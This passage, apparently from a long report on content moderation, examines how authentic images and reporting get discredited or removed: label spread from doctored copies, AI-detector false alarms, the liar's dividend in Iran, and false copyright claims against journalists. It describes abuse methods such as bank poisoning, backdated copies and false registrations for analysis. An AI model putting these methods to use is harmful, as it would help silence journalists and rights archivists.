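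### Does human review make collisions harmless?

Apple claimed that bad entries in its database could not by themselves cause anyone to be reported, because a reviewer would see that the pictures did not show child abuse. This argument is strong because the two images in a collision look different to a person. A better attack may produce matches faster or with less visible damage, but less damage makes it easier for the reviewer to see that the picture is harmless. The reviewer also doesn't need to see the banked image. Apple's reviewers would not have had it, and they only had to decide whether the pictures in front of them showed abuse.

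Human review could also reveal failed attacks. Apple's reviewers were to refer harmless matches to its engineers, who could then trace the cause. On an ordinary server, as Prokos and colleagues acknowledge, checking a match does not further reduce the user's privacy, because the provider can already see the file. If a competent person always checked the file before the platform acted, forced matches would be little more than a nuisance.

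Platforms often act on a match before anyone looks at it. Meta's banks have removed matching videos automatically, and language models now handle many of its reviews. The volume of matches helps explain why. If each review takes 30 seconds, the 50,000 false matches a day estimated earlier for PhotoDNA at its stricter threshold would take 52 eight-hour shifts, which a large company could staff. The 1.6 million a day at the looser threshold would take nearly 1,700. An attacker can deliberately add to the load, and Roboflow warned that altered images could flood Apple's review queue with junk. Even a careful review comes too late for a news photograph if the platform hides the picture until the review is finished.

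Reviewers may also see too little. The person who approves a crafted entry can't tell from it which other pictures share its hash. When an authentic picture later matches, a reviewer who sees only that picture can reject the match if the picture is plainly harmless. Apple's argument is convincing for child abuse images because a reviewer can usually identify them from the picture alone. But footage of an attack can be propaganda in one post and reporting in another, and a reviewer who sees only the footage can't tell which it is.

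Encryption creates a different problem, because the provider can review a match only if the system reveals the private file. Scheffler and Mayer conclude that any such automatic disclosure weakens the basic guarantee of encryption. Apple's design limited the disclosure to low-resolution copies of the matching pictures, and only after about 30 matches. But in the scenario Hooda and colleagues studied, the attacker may be the agency that receives the matches or an employee who reviews them. The attack then succeeds when the reviewer opens the picture, even if the reviewer correctly judges it harmless.

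### Correct matches, wrong judgements

None of the technical defences would have prevented the removal of the Colombian cartoon, because the mistake was the decision to add it to the bank. The posts showed the same drawing as the banked image, so a certified hash, two different types of hash or a second model would still have matched them. A person comparing the pictures side by side would have confirmed the match.

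A reviewer has to judge the picture again to catch such a mistake. Apple's reviewers would have done this, because they would have had no banked image to compare and would have had to decide whether each picture showed abuse. A reviewer who checks only whether the software matched the right image will approve the removal. More accurate matching makes a misjudged entry more damaging. If the hash had been harder to evade, Meta would have found and removed even more copies of the cartoon.

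## Doctored copies that discredit or pull down the original

Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed Donald Trump with a raised fist after a gunman tried to kill him on 13 July 2024. Somebody then altered the picture so that the Secret Service agents around Trump were smiling. USA Today exposed the altered version two days later. Facebook put a fact-checker's warning on it, but its software also put the warning on some copies of Vucci's original. According to PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake* (2024), the company admitted the error and apologised on 29 July.

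The altered picture is a near-duplicate fake, an altered or AI-made copy that closely resembles a genuine image or recording. Such a copy can harm the original through label spread, when matching software applies the fake's label or removal to the genuine picture, as happened to Vucci's picture. It can also harm the original without software, if people see the copy exposed as a fake and stop believing the genuine picture too.

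### Why the hash needs no flaw

An attacker who wants two different-looking pictures to match has to exploit a weakness in the hash function. Two pictures that look alike match because the function works as its designers intended. Suppose someone changes one face in the protest photograph from the 16-bit example, and a platform puts the doctored copy in its bank:

```
Doctored copy in the bank     0010 0111 1010 0100
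Compressed copy of the fake   0010 0101 1010 0101   distance 2
Authentic photograph          0010 0111 1010 0110   distance 1
```

The platform needs a threshold of at least 2 to catch the compressed fake, but any such threshold also catches the authentic photograph, which is at a distance of only 1. This can happen because compression slightly changes the whole picture, while a forger can reverse its meaning by changing a small patch. PDQ, for example, smooths and shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 points before hashing it. A face a tenth as wide as the picture is then about six points wide, and its mouth two or three.

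Human review is also less reliable here than against collisions, in which the two pictures look different. A near-duplicate fake looks like the original, so a reviewer comparing them may confirm the match unless somebody points out the alteration.

The forger needs other people to judge the fake, but doesn't need a copy of the hash function or any knowledge of the bank. According to the Oversight Board's November 2025 ruling *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, Meta's independent fact-checkers choose what to rate and give priority to viral posts. They cannot review every suspicious post in their queue, and posts drop out after seven days. Many fakes therefore never receive a rating that could spread. When a fake is rated, the rating is correct, so better fact-checking would not protect the original.

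### How Meta extends a verdict to copies

Meta had recognised this problem four years before the Trump photograph. Its *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) introduced SimSearchNet, a neural network for finding near-exact copies of images that fact-checkers had rated false, which was part of a system that checked every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram. In April 2020, Meta put warnings on about 50 million items based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 items per article. It illustrated the danger with a picture that looked almost the same as a false one but had a harmless banner, and so should not have matched.

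Later that year, Meta added text recognition, which compares the words in two pictures. Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) combined text recognition with perceptual hashes in PIXELMOD, a research system that finds images on Twitter that may need a warning label. Text recognition can distinguish one banner from another, but the doctored Trump picture differed from the original only in the agents' faces. In *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020), Meta promised "few false positives" from its improved model, SimSearchNet++, but gave no error rate.

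A genuine picture that is wrongly labeled can lose most of its audience. Meta reported in May 2020 that 95 percent of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. It did not report how many would have skipped the post anyway, so the warning's effect is smaller than that figure suggests.

In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024), then Meta's vice president for global policy, blamed the Trump error on the same kind of matching and described the two pictures as only "subtly (although importantly) different". The label's wording made the error worse. Entrepreneur quotes it as "Independent fact-checkers reviewed a similar photo and said it was altered", which was literally true, but readers who saw it beneath the genuine picture would naturally conclude that the genuine picture was doctored. Neither Kaplan nor PetaPixel reports any sign that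 the forger wanted the original to be labeled.

Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme in the United States but continues it elsewhere. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its contracts with fact-checkers abroad until the end of 2026. Under Meta's *How fact-checking works*, near-identical copies of a rated post receive the same notice and may be shown to fewer people. Posts rated False or Altered have their reach cut the most. Accounts that repeatedly share such posts can lose the ability to earn money or to register as a news page.

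Meta limits how far a rating spreads by asking the fact-checker where the falsehood is. If a genuine photograph has a false caption and the fact-checker rates the two together, the rating applies only to posts that combine them. But if the falsehood is in the picture itself, the rating applies to every post with the same or nearly the same picture, probably including the original.

Meta also defines a near-identical post as one that makes the same debunked claim with "minor variations in formatting or overlay text". Vucci's photograph does not show the agents smiling, so under this definition it should never have received the label. However, matching software compares pictures and sounds, which don't reliably show what a post claims.

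The Board's ruling concerned the opposite error, in which Meta's matching missed a video that repeated a debunked claim. Facebook users had dubbed chants of support for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, over footage of a protest in Serbia. Fact-checkers rated several versions false, but the version in this case also had a patriotic song on its soundtrack, which was enough to prevent a match. The Board considered the song a minor variation that left the false claim intact. Eight months before missing this video, Meta's matching had caught a photograph that did not repeat a debunked claim.

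The Oversight Board has pressed Meta to label more copies. It called Meta's failure to label all instances of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) criticised Meta's "narrow approach" to extending ratings and argued that covering very similar videos could have limited the harm. That case involved an AI-generated video of destruction in Haifa with more than 700,000 views, so there was no genuine original that wider matching could have labelled by mistake. With a doctored copy, the original is one of the closest matches, so wider matching makes the label more likely to spread to it.

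The Board acknowledged some of this risk in the Duterte ruling, noting that automatic labels could be applied to posts that criticise or debunk a video. It recommended a separate queue in which fact-checkers could examine posts that are similar but not near-identical. Meta replied in *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) that fact-checkers outside the United States already have such a tool, while its software continues to label near-exact duplicates automatically. Having people review similar posts is safer for genuine pictures than labelling those posts automatically, but it doesn't help when a doctored copy is so close to the original that the software treats the two as duplicates.

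### Notes written by users

In the United States, Meta now relies on Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, Meta uses software to look for identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, then asks contributors whether the note belongs on those as well. It adds the note to those posts only if enough contributors agree.

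If this rule had applied to the Trump photograph, people would have had a chance to stop the label before it reached the original. A mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken rating, because Meta does not reduce the reach of posts with notes. The person who posted the picture can ask other contributors to review the note, but it stays up during the review.

These notes are still rare on the posts that professional fact-checkers examine. In September 2026, Indicator found that only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 carried one, compared with 20.5 percent on X. A system that adds few notes will seldom mislabel an original, but it will leave many fakes uncorrected.

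X, formerly Twitter, introduced its own image matching in 2023. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* reported that a contributor could mark a note as being "about the image", and the note would then appear on every post that the software identified as containing the same image. At first, only contributors with a strong record could do this. The company warned that the software would make errors in both directions, and said it had tuned it to avoid false matches even if that meant missing some copies. This tuning protects unrelated pictures better than the original of a doctored image, because the original may resemble the fake more closely than many copies of the fake do.

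The best-documented errors on X are missed copies. ProPublica examined 2,000 posts containing debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas war and found no note on about 80 percent of them. In some cases a debunked image carried a note in one post but not in another, although X had announced improvements to its matching partway through the period. The study did not measure how often notes wrongly appeared on genuine posts.

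A note can also be wrong about a genuine picture from the start. Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, described a note on X that called a real, graphic image from the war AI-generated. The note later disappeared. In November 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review reported on a draft note that wrongly disputed footage of a "No Kings" protest shown by the broadcaster MSNBC. People circulated a screenshot of the draft before other contributors had finished rating it, and accusations of manipulation followed. Meta's rule about near-identical posts and X's cautious matching could not have stopped such a screenshot from spreading.

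### The war photograph of October 2023

A few days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel's official accounts posted a photograph that they said showed the burnt body of a baby. The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared it. Another commentator, Jackson Hinkle, replied with a screenshot from AI or Not, a free detection tool that had classified the photograph as AI-generated. One post with such a screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

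Hany Farid, an image forensics expert who helped develop PhotoDNA, examined the photograph for 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* and found no sign that AI had made any of it. The straight lines of a table leg and the directions of the shadows were consistent, which was rare in images produced by the AI generators of the time. Farid's own classifiers and four other tools that the reporter tried all classified it as real. Farid could not tell what the photograph showed or when it was taken, so his analysis supports its authenticity but not the official description of it.

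The maker of AI or Not later changed the tool's verdict to "inconclusive", explaining that the image was compressed and that somebody had altered it to obscure identifying details. That ordinary precaution, taken for decency or privacy, may have contributed to the false alarm.

Farid told 404 Media that such tools reach about 90 percent accuracy at best, and that dozens of them exist. Suppose that each of ten tools wrongly flags one genuine photograph in ten, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given genuine photograph is then

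1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Anyone who wants to dispute a real picture can try several tools and publish only the result that suits them. It is unclear from 404 Media's account whether Hinkle did this or simply believed the first result.

In the same dispute, someone circulated a near-duplicate fake of the photograph, with a living puppy in place of the body. Poynter reported that users offered it as proof against the first picture, and that Provereno's fact-checkers looked into both. This fake could do harm without being exposed, because viewers who took it for the original would conclude that the picture of the body was the forgery. Those who shared it as proof were deliberately disputing the photograph, but these accounts do not identify the person who made it or their motive.

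A note on X, preserved in the Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), stated that the photo with the puppy was fake and the other was real. If matching software had copied this note onto the genuine photo, readers would still have learned which version to trust. The label on Vucci's picture did not specify what was false about the altered version, so it misled readers once it appeared on the original.

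The false verdict persists despite the detector's correction. The OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes the photograph as AI-generated and "confirmed as fake by detection tools". The summary is marked as written by AI, and the OECD adds that such entries do not represent its official views. A reader or program that consults the monitor will still find the photograph listed as a fake.

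### Doubt as a weapon in Iran

The liar's dividend is the benefit people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake. On WNYC Studios' *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, the researcher Mahsa Alimardani explained that public worry about deepfakes is enough to create it. A person caught on camera can benefit without forging anything, because viewers know the footage could have been forged.

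Many examples come from Iran's mass protests of January 2026, when the authorities restricted the internet and little footage got out. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that the monitoring company NewsGuard found seven AI-generated videos of the protests, with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. According to a summary of The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran*, the crackdown appears to have killed thousands of people, and the many photographs and videos of it have faced accusations of AI manipulation.

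A widely shared image of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-generated. Supporters of the regime then used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, at Kahrizak. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) verified several videos from the morgue, some filmed in the courtyard where a woman stands in the real photograph. The videos confirmed that the scene had taken place.

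The regime's supporters exploited the fake deliberately, but they did not necessarily make it. An opponent of the government could have generated it to convey the scale of the killing, and it would have served the regime just as well once somebody exposed it. The fake could also discredit the real photograph without closely copying it. A perceptual hash would probably not match two different views of a morgue, but people connect them because both are presented as showing the same event.

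It can be reasonable to trust a real picture less after seeing a fake one. Suppose nine in ten pictures from a place are genuine, and then a flood of fakes reduces the share to five in ten. A viewer who cannot tell them apart has good reason to lower their confidence in any single picture from 90 to 50 percent. But they would be wrong to treat a fake as evidence that the event did not happen. France 24 restored confidence in the photograph by finding other recordings of the same place, which is harder when a government has cut off the internet.

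An official can create the same problem by sharing a fake of a real event. The Oversight Board noted that during the June 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely AI-generated, although Israel did attack the prison. The Board saw the same confusion in Iran and Venezuela in 2026, where some people called fakes authentic and others called authentic material fake. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue that AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with permanent doubt.

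These cases show that people use fakes to dispute genuine evidence and that the disputes can reach large audiences, but not how many viewers changed their minds. Some of the 21 million views of the post about the war photograph came from people who already distrusted Israel's account, and some came from people who rejected the post.

### A sharpened copy made in good faith

People trying to draw attention to a genuine photograph can discredit it without meaning to. In April 2026, Alimardani wrote in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* about women held in Iranian prisons under threat of execution. People who claimed to be defending the women had used AI tools to enhance real photographs until they looked manufactured, and had published wholly AI-generated portraits beside them. Alimardani argued that this made the women's cases harder to defend, because human rights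 work depends on credible documentation.

A harder case is an enhancement that looks natural but changes a fact. For example, a volunteer at a human rights group might use an AI tool to sharpen a blurred phone picture of a policeman beating a protester. The tool replaces a smudge on the policeman's helmet with a legible number that it invented, and the volunteer posts the result in good faith.

The sharpened picture fits the definition of a near-duplicate fake because it is an altered copy that closely resembles a genuine image. It is still as good as the original for showing that a policeman beat a protester, but it is worthless for identifying the policeman and could endanger an officer who was not there. Whether it should be called a fake therefore depends on the claim someone uses it to support.

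A fact-checker would be correct to rate the sharpened picture as Altered, but if Meta's software then extended that rating to the blurred original, it would discredit the only sound evidence of the beating. A person applying Meta's own definition would not extend the rating, because the original contains no claim about the number. The fact-checker could also reduce the harm from such a mistake by stating that the helmet number is unreliable but the beating is not in dispute.

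The volunteer's good faith affects whether this counts as an attack, but it makes no difference to the matching or to a viewer who later learns that the number was invented. It does make the problem easier to prevent, since an honest person can disclose the enhancement. Under the rules the Oversight Board describes, fact-checkers cannot rate a picture's authenticity once it carries one of Meta's AI labels. A disclosed enhancement is therefore less likely to receive an Altered rating that could spread to the original, although AI labels can also be applied to real photographs. Posting the blurred original next to the sharpened copy would also let viewers see that the number came from the tool.

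## False ownership claims against authentic reporting

A copyright complaint can take down a recording that everyone accepts as genuine, because the complaint concerns only who owns the recording. In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the entire channel of Monitori, an investigative outlet in Georgia, after complaints about three videos. One was about the Hermès handbags of a politician's wife. A complainant said that Monitori had copied his thumbnail images, but nobody disputed the reporting.

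### From complaint to removal

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects platforms from damages over what their users post. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) explains that a platform keeps this protection only if it has an effective system for removing material after a complaint and a policy on repeat infringers. A platform can therefore owe large damages if it ignores a valid complaint, but it risks little by obeying a false one.

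Anyone can send YouTube a removal request through a public form by identifying the work and the video and claiming ownership. Staff reject requests that look incomplete or false, but YouTube says in its copyright transparency report that it cannot determine whether a claimant holds the copyright. If YouTube accepts the request, it removes the video and gives the channel a strike, and it can terminate a channel that gets three strikes.

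The uploader can respond with a counter-notice, a legal request to restore the video. YouTube forwarded to claimants only 21 percent of the counter-notices it received over removals from the second half of 2023. It rejected most of the others because they lacked required details or did not explain the uploader's right to the material. Once YouTube forwards a counter-notice, the claimant has ten business days to show evidence of legal action, or YouTube restores the video. A false claimant who doesn't intend to sue will lose when that deadline passes, but by then a news video may have been offline for more than two weeks.

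A counter-notice must also include the uploader's address. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, the law requires the company to share the counter-notice with the claimant, although a lawyer can file it on the uploader's behalf. A journalist in hiding who can't find a lawyer must choose between losing the video and giving an address to a claimant who may be working for the people the video exposed.

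### From match to removal

Content ID, YouTube's fingerprint registry, compares every upload with reference files from copyright owners, even if no one has complained. If it finds a match, it applies the action the owner chose in advance, which may be to take the video's advertising revenue, block the video or just track it. The registry works much like the hash banks that platforms keep for illegal content, except that outsiders supply the entries.

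YouTube gives only approved rights holders direct access to Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports 7,626 approved rights holders, of whom 4,454 used the system that year. Many smaller owners use it through a distributor that has access.

A Content ID claim doesn't normally bring a strike, but contesting one can lead to a removal request, which does. At each stage, one side has to act or lose:

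| Stage | Who must act | What they must provide | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal request | Claimant | A statement of ownership and the video's address | The video stays up |
| Counter-notice | Uploader | An explanation of their right to the material, and an address | The video stays down |
| Reply to counter-notice | Claimant | Evidence of legal action within 10 business days | YouTube restores the video |
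| Content ID match | Uploader | A dispute giving a reason | The claim stands |
| Reply to dispute | Claimant | A decision to keep the claim, within 30 days | The claim lapses |
| Appeal | Uploader | A further objection | The claim stands |
| Reply to appeal | Claimant | A formal removal request within 7 days | The claim lapses |

On YouTube, the claimant decides the outcome of a dispute. The platform leaves ownership questions to the two parties and, if they can't agree, to a court.

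False claimants use these procedures in three ways. In a bare false complaint, they assert ownership without offering a copy of the work. With a backdated copy, they publish the genuine recording under a false earlier date and present it as the original. In a false registration, they enter the recording in a registry as their own, and the matching software then makes claims against the true source. Only false registration exploits automated matching. It has the same effect as bank poisoning but doesn't require altering the recording.

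### Complaints for hire

The complaints against Monitori were claims made without evidence. *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and Monitori, describes how a reporter posed as a customer who wanted videos taken down and wrote to an address in YouTube's notice. A man answered almost immediately and offered to quote a price. He said that he worked from India, that his "agency" charged between $3,000 and $5,000, and that he had terminated Monitori's channel. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video.

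The man said he didn't know who had ordered the takedown, because the client had gone through another vendor. YouTube restored the channel but did not answer OCCRP's questions. A few days later, Facebook took down Monitori's page after another false claim, and restored it when the outlet objected.

The prices come from one seller talking to an apparent customer, so they are weak evidence of what the market charges. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a similar trade in a Florida lawsuit, where a publisher of dog photograph books accuses a rival of hiring a contractor to file false notices against the publisher's Meta pages. The contractor allegedly offered to withdraw the strikes and name his client if the publisher deactivated its pages for 30 hours, so that he could collect his fee. If sellers commonly work through intermediaries, as the man in India said he did, identifying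 the claimant will often not identify the client.

### Who is behind the campaigns

Journalists and archivists in several countries reported waves of complaints in 2026. The evidence usually shows that the complaints were false but rarely identifies who organised them.

| Target | Known | Suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Monitori, Georgia | A hired claimant who said he worked from India | The client is unknown |
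| Independent media, Kazakhstan | A gamer in Pakistan filed one complaint | Press freedom advocates link the wave to a government crackdown; the culture ministry denies blocking anyone |
| AHRCA, a rights group covering Uzbekistan from France | No claimant named | The organiser is unknown |
| Archives of the 2024 uprising, Bangladesh | Several online groups claimed responsibility for takedowns | The archivists suspect ties to politicians connected with the trials |
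| Exiled media, Azerbaijan | A member of parliament filed one complaint in 2025 | The outlets suspect a single organiser behind the complaints of August 2026 |

*From prosecutions to bans and spurious copyright claims* (2026), by the press freedom group Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that false copyright claims have targeted more than a dozen leading journalists and outlets in Kazakhstan since January. It also cites a Reporters Without Borders investigation, which found that complainants had posed as representatives of L'Oréal and Giorgio Armani. The satirist Azamat Omarov repeatedly reported removals by YouTube and Instagram in the weeks before police arrested him in July. Another journalist, Dinara Yegeubayeva, restricted access to her own YouTube videos, which the platform had left up, to avoid further complaints.

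One of the targets, Lukpan Akhmedyarov, had lost his YouTube outlet the year before after a complaint about music samples in its videos. RFE/RL (2025) reported that the complaint came from a channel created only days earlier, which vanished soon after the takedown. Akhmedyarov called the timing suspicious. It suggests that someone created the channel to file the complaint, but it doesn't show who did. OCCRP's reporters traced the complaint against Radio Azattyq, RFE/RL's Kazakh service, to a gamer in Pakistan who claimed copyright in a post about a presidential decree. How the gamer came to file the claim remains unexplained.

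The evidence from Uzbekistan is thinner. In January 2026, YouTube removed the channel of the Association for Human Rights in Central Asia (AHRCA) over alleged copyright infringement, according to a joint statement that AHRCA published. The statement also describes suspensions of the Uzbek outlets Hook Report and Sarpa Media, but those followed complaints about community rules. Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, reports that Facebook blocked the page of the Uzbek journalist Ulugbek Khaydarov after someone filed a complaint in a colleague's name. The colleague told Facebook that the complaint was fraudulent and got no reply.

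In Azerbaijan, the complaints contained signs of fraud. Azerbaijan Internet Watch describes four complaints against Abzas Media, an outlet in exile, between 22 and 25 August. Several complaints under different names came from the same email address. The links to the supposed originals led to the real publishers, none of whom had complained. Meta could have noticed the problem by following the links, but it removed the posts and then blocked the outlet's Instagram page. The outlets say Meta never asked for evidence of ownership.

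### The Bangladeshi archives

The Bangladeshi case involves evidence of possible crimes against humanity. According to Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims*, volunteers had used Facebook to collect recordings of the July 2024 uprising, and the country's International Crimes Tribunal is using a substantial part of them. In February 2026, Meta suspended the July Revolutionary Alliance archive's main page, which had about 547,000 followers. Another archive, The Red July, lost two pages after receiving eight to ten strikes at once.

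A page called Network-71 announced that it would remove The Red July's content and later admitted to false reporting. Other groups posted proof of their takedowns online. These posts are good evidence of who filed at least some of the complaints, though such groups may also take credit for takedowns by others. The archivists describe the groups as aligned with politicians connected to the trials, but Global Voices does not show that any politician ordered the complaints.

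The Alliance also contacted people whose names appeared on complaints, and they said they had filed nothing. But other people made many of the recordings in the archive, and the Alliance doesn't claim to own all of it, which makes a counter-notice harder to write. An archivist can be certain that the claimant is an impostor and still be unable to show permission from the person who made the recording.

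### Backdated copies

A complaint without evidence fails if a reviewer asks for proof, but an attacker can offer a backdated copy as evidence. Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026), says it is "almost trivial" for bad actors to set up and backdate websites that appear to establish ownership. The victim then has to prove that the earlier date is false.

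YouTube lists the "Backdater" among its common types of abuser, so the tactic is real, but YouTube doesn't say how many of its abusers backdate, and Fittarelli's remark does not refer to a particular case. Van der Sar mentions an earlier report that scammers had allegedly used backdating to abuse Rights Manager, Meta's tool for claiming copies of videos, and get strikes issued against the creators. That would combine a backdated copy with a false registration.

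### Registering someone else's recording

One entry in Content ID can affect thousands of videos. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against every other channel that used the footage, including NASA's own. YouTube presents this as an error. An eyewitness could lose control of a video in the same way if a broadcaster registered a whole bulletin that contained it.

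In March 2026, somebody calling themselves "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through the distributor Vydia and deliberately used them to make copyright claims against several of the musician Murphy Campbell's videos, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). Campbell records traditional Appalachian songs, which nobody owns, but she owns the copyright in her own performances. YouTube told her that she was now sharing revenue with the copyright owners. Vydia later released the claims and banned the user, whose identity is not public.

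Campbell's case does not confirm that anyone has registered an AI copy against the musician it imitated. It looked like such a case because AI-made covers of her songs had appeared on her Spotify profile two months earlier. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, says that the two incidents were separate and that AI played no part in the claims. He thinks someone noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the recognition databases and registered them first. Nothing in the published account contradicts him.

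LaManna also argues that it couldn't happen because Content ID requires an exact match, but findings by Arnórsson and colleagues cast doubt on that. They uploaded freely licensed recordings of old classical works, and every claim they received named a different recording, such as a 2010 performance when they had uploaded one from the 1960s. Some claims were for the recording and others for the melody. The researchers could see only the labels on the claims, not the reference files, so mislabelled files may explain some mismatches. Even so, a close AI imitation of a performance might well trigger a claim.

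Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes another case from 2026, in which an AI company's takedown software claimed Samantha Shokin's own recording of a Bulgarian folk song. The case involved no AI copy. YouTube removed the video and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter.

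### Music played at the camera

Some US police officers appear to have played copyrighted music so that valid registry entries would block videos of them. In February 2021 Vice reported that an officer in Beverly Hills had played a Sublime song while an activist was livestreaming on Instagram. The officer did not explain why, so the motive is only suspected. A few months later a sheriff's sergeant in Oakland played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" and told the activists filming him that this would keep their video off YouTube.

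Nobody makes a false ownership claim in such cases, because the record company owns the song and the software would correctly detect it in the video. The officer adds protected sound to an authentic recording while it is being filmed. The Oakland video stayed on YouTube anyway, which is not surprising, since rights holders choose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90 percent of Content ID claims. An officer could have more success with a song whose owner blocks every match. The person filming can mute the music afterwards, but that also removes whatever the officer said over it, and it comes too late for a livestream.

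### What the dispute figures measure

Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's account of YouTube's latest report. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. Those who appealed after losing a dispute won three times in four. Only 10,698 cases reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1 percent of these led to a lawsuit.

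The low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because many people who receive wrongful claims probably don't dispute them. A claim may cost the owner of a small channel a few cents, while contesting it to the end risks a strike. A white paper by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described how creators who depend on YouTube avoid anything that might endanger their accounts (quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*). According to YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023, 94 percent of uploaders whose disputes failed did not appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so those who gave up would probably have won less often, but some of them would have won.

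A dispute succeeds when the claimant releases the claim or lets 30 days pass without answering, so a successful dispute is not a ruling that the claim was wrong. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 claims, 21 of which ended because the claimant never replied.

A better test is to upload material whose legal status is known. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with 790 of the classical recordings, which YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. The system claimed 359 of them, or 45 percent, and had correctly recognised the composition in 93 percent of those claims. Most of the errors were therefore in the rights information attached to the reference files, as in the Colombian cartoon case, where the error was in the bank rather than the match.

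The 45 percent rate doesn't apply to claims in general, because classical works exist in many similar recordings and are an unusually hard case. But if even 1 percent of the undisputed claims in 2025 were wrong, that would be about 25 million claims, nearly three times as many as uploaders overturned.

The figures for removal requests have a similar gap. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6 percent of the requests sent through the public form in 2025 to be likely false assertions of ownership, but that figure includes only the attempts they caught. When a false request succeeds, as one did against Monitori, YouTube would count it as an ordinary removal under its categories.

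### Speed, penalties and verification

Rights holders have a strong case for fast removal, because a new film or song can lose much of its value in days. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised clips with more than 250 million views in total. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's remake of *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube, some perhaps instead of buying a ticket. A freelance photographer whose pictures of a riot are being copied has even less time and no legal department, so if platforms demanded full proof of ownership before acting, the photographer would suffer more than Disney.

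Existing tools also miss copyrighted material. In the same audit, 45 percent of 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings drew no claim. No staff could examine every complaint by hand, since Google's search engine alone processed over 5 billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*.

Penalties could deter false claims without slowing honest ones. US law allows people to sue a claimant who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing. But in a case brought by Channel 781 News, a group of citizen journalists, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that a claimant only has to believe that the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable and self-serving. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that EFF, which represents the group, will appeal. The ruling would not excuse the man who sold the Monitori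 takedown, since he presumably knew that the videos weren't his, but he is hard to sue because he is far away and his name is uncertain. In India, creators whom scammers have extorted with false strikes are petitioning the Delhi High Court, according to SFLC.in's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026).

Verifying claimants' identities would directly address the impersonation. YouTube's reviewers found likely abuse in 6.17 percent of requests made through the public form in the second half of 2023, compared with 0.96 percent through a tool for creators who have shown a recurring need for it and practically none through the version for large companies. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of verification, because YouTube gives the other two tools to people with a record of valid requests. But an identity check would have made it much harder to file complaints as L'Oréal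 or to use one email address for several names.

Checking claimants' identities would not have stopped the member of parliament in Azerbaijan, who complained under his own name. After his complaint, Meta suspended Meydan TV's Instagram page, which had close to a million followers, and rejected the outlet's counter-notice. Campbell's case showed that vetting a distributor does not mean its customers have been vetted.

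Diana Okremova heads the Legal Media Center in Kazakhstan, and Facebook suspended her own account over a copyright complaint. She told CPJ that platforms shouldn't block the accounts of journalists and public figures on the basis of a single complaint. This would do little harm to rights holders. A studio needs a pirated film taken down within hours, but it can usually wait a few weeks for a decision on whether to block the account that posted it.

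## Making a real photograph read as AI-generated

In a reversal attack, someone uses the tools for checking authenticity to make a real photograph appear synthetic. A copyright claimant, by contrast, can get a photograph taken down without disputing that it is genuine.

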